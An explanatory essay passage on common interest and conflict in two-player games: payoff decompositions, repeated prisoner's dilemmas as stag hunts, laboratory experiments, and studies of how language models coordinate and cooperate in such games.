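Both games involve some common interest and some conflict, so it is natural to ask how much of each. Dafoe and colleagues treat the extent of common interest as a matter of degree. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, offer a way to separate the two ingredients. If a cell of the payoff table gives the row player a and the column player b, it can be written as

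(a, b) = ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) + ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2).

In the first term, both players receive the average of their payoffs in each cell, which makes a game of pure common interest. In the second, one player gains half the difference between their payoffs and the other loses the same amount, which makes a game of pure conflict. The two games add up to the original.

Kalai and Kalai use the split to work out what two people should each receive if they can make a binding deal. In their example, two hot-dog sellers choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200, and divide the customers equally if they choose the same place. The first seller makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. Each does better at the beach whatever the other does, so they both go there and make $300 and $100. If the second moved to the airport while the first stayed at the beach, they would make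 $680 in total, but the second would make only $80 of it.

In the shared part of this game, the sellers can get at most $340 each. In the conflict part, each tries to get as far ahead of the other as possible, so both go to the beach, which gives the first seller an advantage of $100 and the second an equal disadvantage. Adding the parts gives $440 and $240. The sellers can reach these amounts if the second goes to the airport and the first pays the second $160. Both are then better off than when they shared the beach.

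The same split applies to the five games. The entries below follow the order of the earlier payoff tables, from top left to bottom right. The conflict part shows the row player's payoffs, and the column player's are the same numbers with the signs reversed.

| Game | Shared part | Conflict part |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting game | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Hi-Lo | 2, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Battle of the sexes | 1.5, 0, 0, 1.5 | 0.5, 0, 0, −0.5 |
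| Stag hunt | 4, 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 0, −1.5, 1.5, 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 0, −2.5, 2.5, 0 |

The friends in the meeting game can miss each other even though the game has no conflict part. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always raises the shared part, the players' average payoff, so two players who cared only about that average would have no coordination problem. All the difficulty comes from the conflict part, which adds 2.5 to the payoff for defecting whatever the partner does.

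Some prisoner's dilemmas still leave a coordination problem when both players care about the average payoff. This happens whenever mutual defection pays each player more than the average of T (the payoff for defecting against a cooperator) and S (the payoff for cooperating against a defector). Gold and Sugden's version, with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, becomes a variant of Hi-Lo for this reason.

The stag hunt meets that condition, so its shared part resembles Hi-Lo. If the hunters cared only about their average payoff, Ann would hunt stag as long as the probability of Ben joining her was at least 1/6. The conflict part adds 1.5 to the payoff for hunting hare, whatever Ben does, which raises the threshold to 2/3. The hunters therefore have two reasons for fear. They might fail to match, which would be bad for the pair, and the one who hunted stag would bear the whole loss.

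Raising T to 5 creates a temptation to defect, but it also lifts the average payoff of a mismatched pair from 1.5 to 2.5, above the 2 that they would get if both hunted hare. Switching from hare to stag now raises the average whatever the other hunter does, so the shared part no longer has a coordination problem. However, the conflict is now severe enough to make hare the better choice for each hunter.

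The battle of the sexes has both problems. Its shared part is the meeting game with a prize of 1.5, and its conflict part pulls each person towards their own favourite. If whoever got their favourite paid the other 0.5, the conflict would disappear, because both would end up with 1.5 wherever they met. But they would still have the friends' problem, since they would have to choose between the opera and the boxing. An experiment by Penczynski and others, described by Rojo Arjona and colleagues, split the payoffs of such games to draw attention to the common interest. Players matched more often when the shared payoffs were highly salient, but the conflict still made matching harder.

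### Does the split depend on the units?

Adding Ann's payoff to Ben's assumes that the two are in the same units, which they usually aren't in game theory. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change that player's preferences, including preferences between gambles, so it doesn't change the game. *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer*, a post on the LessWrong forum, makes this point with matching pennies, in which Alice wins if two coins match and Bob wins if they don't. Their payoffs always add up to the same total if a win is worth 1 to each, but the total varies if Alice's win is written as 100, even though neither player's preferences have changed.

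The objection is damaging because multiplying one player's payoffs by a constant can change which outcome counts as best for the pair, though nothing about the players has changed. If one friend's payoffs in the meeting game are tripled, each successful meeting pays 1 and 3. The split then gives a shared part of 2 and a conflict part of 1 in the second friend's favour, even though the friends still agree about everything. In the prisoner's dilemma, tripling the column player's payoffs changes the shared part from 3, 2.5, 2.5 and 1 to 6, 7.5, 2.5 and 2. The outcome with the highest average is now the one where the column player exploits the row player.

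Kalai and Kalai (2010), in *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*, avoid the difficulty by assuming that payoffs are amounts of money, that the players value each extra dollar equally, and that they can pay each other, so they can transfer payoffs one to one. This is reasonable for hot-dog sellers but less so for a couple choosing how to spend an evening, who wouldn't usually pay each other. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) applies a similar split to rules for dividing the gains from a bargain. It proves that John Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the two players' gains over what they would get without a deal, is the only one that both fits the split and gives results that don't depend on the players' units. That is useful for settling terms, but it doesn't measure how much conflict a game contains.

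Another approach would avoid comparing the players' payoffs. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, call two games strategically equivalent if, whatever the others do, switching from one choice to another changes a player's payoff by the same amount in both games. This keeps everything that determines best replies, but it discards too much for the present purpose. It makes the prisoner's dilemma equivalent to a game in which both players get 0 if both cooperate, 2 if one does and 3 if neither does. Defecting still adds 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, as in the original game, but both players now want mutual defection, so there is no dilemma.

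Distinctions that don't add one player's payoff to another's are more reliable. If all of Ann's payoffs are multiplied by ten, she still needs to be two-thirds sure that Ben will hunt stag before she does, and she still loses by deserting him if he does. In the battle of the sexes, the couple still rank the opera and the boxing in opposite orders. So we can say that the stag hunt involves fear without temptation, and that the battle of the sexes combines a need to match with a dispute over which match to choose. But we would have to decide how much a point for one player is worth in points for the other before we could say that one game contains more common interest.

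## Does repeating a prisoner's dilemma turn it into a coordination problem?

In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, Ann and Ben have no later round, but as flatmates they share a kitchen for months. If Ann leaves the washing-up today, Ben can leave it tomorrow, so she has to weigh what she gains now against what she will lose later from his reaction.

That later loss matters more if a later round is likely. Suppose that after each round Ann and Ben play again with probability δ (delta), and otherwise stop. A payoff of 3 in the next round is then worth 3δ now, and a payoff of 3 in the round after that is worth 3δ². Economists call this discounting, and they use the same formula for people who are sure to meet again but are impatient. Someone who gets 3 in every round has an expected total of 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.75, the game lasts four rounds on average and the expected total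 is 12.

Repetition helps only if the game is open-ended. If Ann and Ben knew that they would play exactly ten rounds, they would have no future cooperation to protect in the tenth, so both would defect. Nothing they did in the ninth round could then affect the tenth, so they would defect in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### From dilemma to stag hunt

Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let δ be 0.75. Suppose each player chooses between two plans for the whole game. One is to defect in every round. The other, the trigger strategy, is to cooperate until the partner defects and then defect in every later round.

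If both follow the trigger strategy, they each get 3 in every round, for a total of 12. If Ann always defects and Ben follows the trigger strategy, she gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. The later rounds are worth 0.75/0.25, or 3, so her total is 8. Ben gets nothing in the first round and the same amount as Ann in the later rounds, so his total is 3. If both always defect, they each get a total of 4.

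| Repeated dilemma | Trigger | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| Always defect | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

This is a stag hunt. Ann loses 4 by always defecting if Ben follows the trigger strategy, and loses 1 by following the trigger strategy if Ben always defects. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to follow the trigger strategy, and also for both to always defect. Which plan Ann should choose depends on what she expects Ben to do.

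In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) uses a calculation of this kind to reinterpret Hobbes's reply to the "Foole," who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes answered that no society would knowingly accept such a person. Skyrms treats the Foole as someone who always defects and Hobbes's reply as a description of the trigger strategy. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a 0.6 chance of another round, two trigger players can expect 7.5 each and two constant defectors 5 each. When a constant defector meets a trigger player, the defector can expect 7 and the trigger player 4.

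Hobbes's reply therefore works only on a Foole who thinks that others will cooperate too. In Skyrms's example, Ann should follow the trigger strategy only if she is at least two-thirds sure that Ben will, which happens to be the same confidence she needed to hunt stag with him. Skyrms concludes that repetition turns the problem of cooperation from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but does not solve it.

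### Two thresholds

How likely does another round have to be? The trigger strategy is an equilibrium if Ann can't gain by always defecting against it:

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. Below 0.5, the repeated game is still a prisoner's dilemma. In general, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P).

The sucker's payoff, S, does not appear in this formula, because the calculation assumes that Ann is certain of Ben's cooperation. She might not be. If she thinks he is equally likely to follow either plan, she should compare the sum of her two possible payoffs from the trigger strategy with the sum from always defecting:

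3/(1 − δ) + δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ) + 1/(1 − δ)

This simplifies to 3 + δ ≥ 6 − 4δ, so cooperation is risk-dominant as well as an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.6. The general formula for this threshold is (T − R + P − S)/(T − S), where the numerator is the sum of greed (T − R) and fear (P − S). If betrayal left the victim with −5 instead of 0, cooperation would still become an equilibrium at 0.5, but it would not become risk-dominant until 0.8.

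Skyrms mentions in a note that cooperation becomes risk-dominant if another round is likely enough. *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo 2011) established the stricter threshold in economics. It lists properties that a rule for choosing among equilibria should have, shows that only one rule has them all, and reports that this rule predicted behaviour well in an experiment. *Prisoners' other Dilemma* (Blonski and Spagnolo 2015) derives the same threshold by measuring how risky it is to cooperate when always defecting is the safe alternative.

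The last column of the table shows how likely Ben must be to follow the trigger strategy for Ann to do no worse by following it too.

| δ | Both trigger | Betrayer | Betrayed | Both defect | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 9 | 10 | 6% |

In every row, Ann loses 1 if she cooperates in the first round with someone who always defects, because she defects from then on. Her gain from cooperating with someone who cooperates in return grows with the expected length of the game. In a long game, it is therefore worth cooperating in the first round even if her partner is probably someone who always defects.

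### An embarrassment of equilibria

So far Ann and Ben have had only two plans to choose from, but in the full game they can make each choice depend on everything that has happened before. This produces an enormous number of equilibria. According to the folk theorem, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if another round is likely enough. The pattern only has to give each player more on average than they could secure alone, which in this dilemma is 1 per round.

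Some of these patterns are unfair. Suppose Ann defects in every third round while Ben always cooperates, and both will defect for good if either departs from this pattern. With δ at 0.75, Ann can expect a total of about 13.9 and Ben about 9.1. Ben would prefer the 12 he would get from full cooperation, but he still can't gain by defecting. Even in the round before Ann is due to defect, when he has the most reason to do it, defecting is worth 8 to him and keeping to the pattern is worth about 8.1. Other patterns are bad for both players. They could threaten each other into cooperating only once every hundred rounds, and with a high enough δ, that would be an equilibrium too.

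The LessWrong post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* builds a broader argument on the folk theorem. Most apparent prisoner's dilemmas in life are repeated, or the people in them have reputations, can sign contracts, or know a good deal about how the others think. Each of these can make cooperation an equilibrium, as in a stag hunt. But there are usually several good equilibria, which favour different people. The post compares this to a version of the battle of the sexes in which two friends have different favourite pubs. If Ben insists on equal treatment, Ann insists on defecting every third round, and each threatens to defect for good if the other refuses, both will end up defecting for good. The post concludes that most collective action problems are bargaining problems.

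One reader of the post tested the claim on five examples of the prisoner's dilemma from Wikipedia. Climate negotiations, personal relationships and the nuclear arms race seemed to fit the pub game well. An athlete's decision whether to take drugs did not, but the reader counted doping as a success because negotiations over a testing agency do fit. Advertising by rival firms was the only failure, because the law restricts what competitors can say to each other. This is one person's judgement about five cases, and the doping example also supports the opposite view. Sports bodies have to bargain over a testing agency because athletes are tempted to cheat, and that temptation remains once the agency exists.

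### Does the stag hunt predict who cooperates?

The table with two plans omits most of the strategies people could use, but it is closer to what they actually do than one might expect. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), the economists Dal Bó and Fréchette got people to reveal their whole strategies. A majority always defected, used the trigger strategy, or used tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the partner's last choice. Replacing the trigger strategy with tit-for-tat leaves every payoff in the table unchanged.

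The thresholds help predict cooperation, but meeting them is not enough to ensure it. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Dal Bó and Fréchette found that where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as people gained experience. But cooperation often failed to take hold even where it was an equilibrium, and risk dominance did not guarantee it either. Their survey of such experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), similarly concludes that cooperation rates are high only when cooperating remains worthwhile despite a lot of doubt about whether the partner will cooperate.

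*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) compares many experiments by how much confidence in the partner a player needs, which is the measure in the last column of the table. This measure strongly predicts how much people cooperate. The relationship is nonlinear and is clearest when the confidence needed is below one half, where cooperation is risk-dominant.

If starting to cooperate in a repeated dilemma is like hunting stag, the same people should tend to do both. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025) report in *Coordination and Cooperation* that people who chose stag in a simple stag hunt were significantly more likely to cooperate in indefinitely repeated games. They suggest that some people are less put off by uncertainty about what a partner will do. The finding is notable because earlier research had little success finding personal characteristics that go with cooperation.

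Attitudes to risky money, which could affect choices in both games, are probably not the main reason why some people hunt stag and others don't. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combined eight earlier stag hunt experiments with a new one. The results held up when the experimenters paid people in chances to win a prize, a method meant to make players neutral towards risk. Still, a correlation between choices in the two games doesn't mean that teaching people to hunt stag would make them cooperate in a dilemma.

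### Does success carry over?

In *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency*, Camerer and Knez (2000) had pairs of students play five rounds of the lowest-effort game that van Huyck and colleagues had used, choosing numbers from 1 to 7. As in the earlier study, nearly all the pairs settled on 7. They then played five rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same numbers. Each student got $2.10 if both chose 7 and $1.50 if both chose 1. If one chose 1 and the other chose 7, the student who chose 1 got $2.70 and the other got $0.90.

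In the first round of the dilemma, 17 of the 24 students (71 per cent) chose 7. In a comparison group of 20 students who played the dilemma twice, 15 per cent chose 7 at the start of the first dilemma and 30 per cent at the start of the second. The earlier success also changed what students expected, since 20 of the 24 guessed that their partner would choose 7. The effect faded over time, but 9 of the 24 still chose 7 in the last round, compared with 2 of the 20 in the comparison group.

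However, the effect largely disappeared when Camerer and Knez gave the dilemma three choices instead of seven. Half of the students who came from the coordination game made the most cooperative choice in the first round, compared with 42 per cent of those playing the dilemma for a second time, and the difference was not statistically significant. The payoffs for full cooperation and full defection were the same as before, so students in the seven-choice version may have carried over a habit of choosing and expecting 7 more than a general trust in their partner.

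Camerer and Knez also describe an experiment by Ahn and others, in which people played eight stag hunts and then one-off prisoner's dilemmas. Those who had reached the stag outcome all eight times cooperated 65 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for those who had never reached it. Part of this gap may come from existing differences between people, since only those who chose stag every time could reach the stag outcome every time. Dal Bó and Fréchette's later result would suggest the same.

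Duffy and Fehr (2014), in *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, found almost no carry-over between games. They recruited 140 students at the University of Pittsburgh, put them in groups of ten, and paired them anonymously with a new partner each round. After each round, a die roll gave the game a five-sixths chance of continuing. Players got 20 cents each if both chose X and 10 cents each if both chose Y. A player who chose X while the other chose Y got nothing. The experimenters changed only the payoff for choosing Y against X. The single-round game was a stag hunt when that payoff was 10 or 15 cents, and a prisoner's dilemma when it was 25 or 30 cents.

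| Order of games | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt (10), dilemma (30), stag hunt (10) | 99% | 7% | 100% |
| Dilemma (30), stag hunt (10), dilemma (30) | 11% | 99% | 9% |
| Stag hunt (15), dilemma (25), stag hunt (15) | 68% | 5% | 67% |
| Dilemma (25), stag hunt (15), dilemma (25) | 10% | 63% | 12% |

The percentages show how often players chose X. In the top row, full cooperation fell to 40 per cent in the first round of the dilemma and kept falling. In the second row, people who had spent about thirty rounds defecting began to cooperate almost as soon as the temptation disappeared.

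The way the two experiments matched players partly reconciles their results. Camerer and Knez kept the same pairs together, so each student knew that their partner had chosen 7 before, whereas Duffy and Fehr's players had to trust a stranger from their group in every round. Duffy and Fehr also kept the labels X and Y throughout, so familiar labels are not enough to sustain cooperation when the game becomes a dilemma.

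### Is coordination the deeper problem?

Coordination may be the deeper of the two problems. Repetition can remove the gain from always defecting, which leaves players with a choice among equilibria. People who choose stag in a stag hunt are also more likely to cooperate in repeated dilemmas, although the stag hunt offers no temptation to defect. Skyrms goes further and treats the whole social contract as a stag hunt, in which the hard part is getting from the bad equilibrium to the good one. In his models, people who meet at random and copy the most successful strategy remain hare hunters, because a lone stag hunter does worst. If people can choose their partners, stag hunters learn to seek each other out and prosper, and hare hunters gradually copy them, provided that people change partners faster than they change strategies.

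Repetition does not remove the temptation to defect. In every round, Ann would still get 5 instead of 3 by defecting on Ben. She holds back because he would find out and respond. This arrangement, like a treaty that a state keeps only for fear of reprisals, is not self-enforcing in Stein's sense.

Unlike in a stag hunt, Ann can gain by defecting if Ben is slow enough to notice. With δ at 0.75, she gets 12 by cooperating throughout. If she defects and Ben notices one round late, she gets 5 twice before he reacts, for a total of 11, so she still does better to cooperate. If he notices two rounds late, she gets 13.25, and cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. In the original stag hunt, a similar delay would give Ann no reason to desert Ben, because she would lose by deserting in every round that he failed to notice.

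Duffy and Fehr's results fit this explanation. If their players had kept the same partner, they would have needed to be only 20 per cent sure that the partner would follow the trigger strategy in the dilemma with the 30-cent temptation. A single round of the easier stag hunt requires 50 per cent. Yet people almost always cooperated in the stag hunt and hardly ever did in the dilemma. When partners change each round, a betrayed player can punish the betrayer only by defecting on other people until defection spreads through the group. Cooperation can still be an equilibrium, but it requires a player to trust the whole group.

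Being good at coordination can even make cooperation harder. Suppose Ann defects once, and she and Ben then coordinate perfectly by agreeing to return to cooperation, because 12 each is better than 4 each. If Ann expects this, defecting gives her 5 now and 0.75 × 12 = 9 later, for a total of 14 instead of the 12 she gets from cooperating, so she will defect. Ben needs a punishment that he would not want to waive. He could require Ann to cooperate for one round while he defects, after which they both go back to cooperating. Ann's total from defecting then drops to 11.75, just below 12, and Ben gets 14 from carrying out the punishment instead of 12 from forgiving her.

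## Do language models coordinate as well as they cooperate?

People who choose stag in laboratory stag hunts are also more likely to cooperate in repeated dilemmas. Researchers now use the same games to test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which increasingly work as agents that deal with other agents. The researchers describe a game in a text prompt and record the model's choice. How well a model coordinates is a poor predictor of whether it will cooperate when defecting has a higher payoff.

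### High scores from defecting

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) tested three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, by having them play games from the 144-game grid against one another. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the options had the neutral names F and J. A model's score was its points divided by the most it could have earned if both players had always chosen in its favour. All three models scored best when one outcome was plainly best for both players. They also did well in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, but poorly in games like the battle of the sexes.

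GPT-4 mostly defected in the dilemma, so the high scores there did not come from cooperating. When a partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 never cooperated again. When told in advance that the partner would do this, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which earns the most points against such a partner. But when told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it went back to cooperating from the third round on.

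GPT-4 lost points through poor coordination in the battle of the sexes. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns, so Akata and colleagues programmed a partner that alternated between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 failed to alternate with the partner, although it could predict what the partner would do. It coordinated better when the prompt asked for that prediction before each choice, so without that prompt it seems to have had the information it needed but not used it.

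A journal version of this work appeared in 2025, and by then some newer models coordinated better. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination by the end of a repeated battle of the sexes, while GPT-4o coordinated moderately well and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Not all language models, then, share GPT-4's trouble with taking turns.

### Matching without talking

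In the battle of the sexes, a model can fail to coordinate by insisting on its preferred option. This can't happen in focal-point games, because the payoff depends only on whether the players match. Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on lists that Bardsley and colleagues had used with people, 14 lists from Amsterdam and 14 from Nottingham. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different random orders. As in the original experiments, the instructions were to pick, guess or coordinate.

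The main comparison pools seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. When picking, these models agreed with one another more often than people did. When trying to coordinate, they were competitive with people on the Amsterdam lists but clearly worse on the Nottingham lists.

Models from one family match more often than models in a mixed group. The table gives the adjusted coordination index for the people and for two model families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. On this index, random choices score 1 and perfect matching on a list of five scores 5. The "culture" rows come from a prompt that told the model where it and its partner were from.

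| | Amsterdam, picking | Amsterdam, coordinating | Nottingham, picking | Nottingham, coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |
| Llama, culture | 2.34 | 2.59 | 2.48 | 2.66 |
| Qwen, culture | 2.98 | 2.80 | 2.47 | 2.31 |

By these figures, the Llama models beat people even in Nottingham, although the paper's commentary on the separate families still puts people ahead there. People in Nottingham raised their score from 1.20 when simply picking to 2.18 when trying to match, while the Llama models, which already scored 2.21 without trying, reached only 2.50. Most of the Llama models' agreement therefore comes from shared habits. The Qwen models with the culture prompt matched less often when they were trying to.

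Some of the models' failures show that their focal points differ from people's. One Nottingham list offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. Another list had the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. Most people chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. That makes it a good focal point for partners who notice it, as the centre of gravity is for Schelling's two mathematicians.

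The culture prompt worked well where local habits made one option stand out. On a list of times of the week, people coordinated on Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When told that both players were from Nottingham, the models nearly always chose Saturday night, and their score rose to 4.74. Naming the city doesn't give the models an unfair advantage, since the people in the original experiment presumably knew which city they were in.

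The prompt didn't help when the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favoured Florida, but the models tended to choose whichever option came first. When a different prompt recommended choosing the option least like the others, the models switched to Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and matched one another about as often as the people had. But a model that chooses Ontario won't match a person who chooses Florida. To measure this problem, Aharon and colleagues mixed people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. The mixed group's coordination score was 0.54 lower than the people's own score in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. With the culture prompt, these differences shrank to 0.09 and 0.49.

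The GPT-oss models have low, medium and high settings for how much they reason before answering, and the higher settings did not clearly improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list, which doesn't help models coordinate when the order is random. With the culture prompt, it often chose 1978 from the list of years because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year. As Ann and Ben found, a longer chain of guesses doesn't help unless both players start from the same guess.

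### Sharing out the discs

Aharon and colleagues also tested the Bargaining Table, a game with conflicting interests. Two players each have a square on a nine-by-nine board scattered with discs of different values. Without talking, each player assigns every disc to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, the player assigned the disc gets its value, but if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value.

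Each disc presents a small battle-of-the-sexes game. Suppose a disc is worth 10. If Blue expects Orange to claim it, Blue gets 0 by conceding and minus 2 by claiming it too. Blue would rather have the disc, but has no reason to break an agreement that gives it to Orange. By Aharon and colleagues' calculations, two players who claim every disc score a combined minus 41.6. People scored a combined 51.5. When a language model took one of the two positions, the total rose to about 61. A simple program that gives each disc to the nearer player did better, with a total of 66 in one position and 76 in the other.

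Here the larger model did improve cooperation, on the broad definition. When GPT-oss-120B replaced GPT-oss-20B, the human player's average payoff rose from 18.8 to 32.0, while the model's own payoff stayed at about 28.5. The human choices came from an earlier experiment with students, so nobody was reacting to the model. A higher reasoning setting again made little difference.

### When defecting pays

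The results are very different when a player can gain by defecting. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas, telling each to maximise its own points. In single-round games, the recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, defected almost every time. The exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The recent models without a reasoning mode defected too, although earlier research had attributed models' lower cooperation to reasoning.

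Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that might make cooperation worthwhile. The table shows what share of the possible gain from full cooperation the models achieved, averaged over the four games.

| Arrangement | How it works | Gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | One round | 7% |
| Reputation, full | New partners each round, with their history and that of their past partners | 23% |
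| Reputation, simple | New partners each round, with their own history only | 32% |
| Repetition | Same partner, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% |
| Mediator | Players may let a third party choose for them, by a rule they know in advance | 70% |
| Contract | Players may agree on payments that depend on what each does | 80% |

Contracts work by changing the players' incentives. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the partner gets 0. Suppose both players sign a contract that requires a lone defector to give the partner 2 points. Defecting on a cooperator now yields 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0. Each player therefore gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the partner does, so a model that maximizes only its own points will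 cooperate.

But the players first have to propose a good contract and accept it. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four kinds of arrangement can support full cooperation as an equilibrium, and point out that universal defection remains one too. As in Ann and Ben's repeated dilemma, the players have a good outcome to coordinate on but may not reach it. With an 80 per cent chance of another round in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, a player needs to be only 25 per cent sure that the partner will follow the trigger strategy. Repetition still recovered only 59 per cent of the possible gain across the four games, so part of the shortfall is a failure to coordinate.

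That result came from a mixed population in which every model played every other. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users repeatedly switching to whichever models scored best. Without any arrangement, the more cooperative models died out and the gain fell from 7 to 2 per cent. With repetition, a mediator or contracts, it rose to 99 per cent or more.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) offer the most direct comparison between games that tempt players to defect and games where cooperating is only risky. They tested nine models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, and all except GPT-4o defected in essentially every one-round prisoner's dilemma. Five of the recent models also played a stag hunt, with the same instruction to maximise their own points and no added arrangement, and they hunted stag at high rates. This is consistent with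 agents that maximise only their own points, since defecting on a cooperator earns extra points only in the dilemma.

In CoopEval, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to settle on stag in the stag hunt. Contracts were the best remedy for the dilemmas, but they were the only arrangement under which GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not solve the stag hunt. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models to reason about. If so, a remedy for the temptation to defect may be of little use to a weaker model whose only problem is trusting the other player.

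### Which company made the model?

In one study, language models varied more in how often they cooperated than in how often they coordinated, which may mean that the two don't draw on one general ability. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of which lasted ten rounds. Coordination rates ranged from 62 to 85 per cent, while cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than the model's size or reasoning capability did.

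Cooperation also changed sharply from one generation to the next. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3. Because these changes are so large, these findings may not hold for models released after the newest of these studies appeared in the summer of 2026.

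Both of Affonso's headline ranges need careful interpretation. The coordination games include matching pennies, a game of pure conflict in which good players match only half the time, so a higher matching rate there isn't better coordination. The cooperation figures compare models that faced different opponents. Nine leading models played only against fixed programs, such as tit-for-tat, while the other 16 also played one another. A model that cooperates only with cooperators will have a higher cooperation rate if its opponents cooperate more. But the difference in opponents can't explain the whole gap between models, because when the opponent had just cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1 per cent.

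Models that otherwise behaved alike differed in the last round. The prompts stated the number of rounds, so the models could work out that nobody could punish a defection in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people in similar experiments. Gemini 3 Pro could evidently coordinate on cooperation while later rounds remained, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 often passed up the gain from defecting even in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 may have valued cooperation for its own sake, or it may not have reasoned about the ending, and we can't tell which from Affonso's experiment.

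### Do games predict teamwork?

Companies are more interested in whether agents can work together than in stag hunts. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on six games and then on a team task.

One game was a version of van Huyck and colleagues' lowest-effort game, with ten players and efforts from 0 to 10, in which nobody gains by slacking alone. In another game, ten players share a pool of 100 tokens and each may take up to 10. Whatever they leave triples in value and is divided equally. A player who takes a token gains 1 and loses only 0.3 from their share of the pool, though the pool's total payout falls by 3. Everyone is therefore tempted to take the maximum. If they all do, each player gets 10 instead of the 30 they would get if nobody took anything.

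The models came close to the best group outcome 64 per cent of the time in the lowest-effort game and 0.5 per cent of the time in the token game. The first figure is impressive compared with the result for the students at Texas A&M, who ended up at the lowest effort in a similar game. But Kumar and colleagues tested ten copies of one model at a time, and one player is less likely to behave differently from the rest in such a group than in a group of 15 students.

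The same models then worked in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports under a shared budget. Models that chose higher effort in the coordination game produced more accurate reports. The association held when Kumar and colleagues controlled for other factors, and they conclude that a cooperative disposition is distinct from general ability. The finding makes sense because agents who share a goal and depend on one another's work face something closer to the lowest-effort game than to a prisoner's dilemma. The finding is weaker evidence about how the same agents would behave if they worked for rival firms.

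### Instructions, familiar games and identical copies

Language models' defection in CoopEval does not show that they lack the ability to cooperate. The models had been told to maximise their own points, and those that defected were following that instruction. Their defection shows how they interpreted the task, and the same models cooperated often once contracts made cooperation the higher-scoring choice. By contrast, a model that chooses chocolate when its partner chooses money has failed at what it was trying to do.

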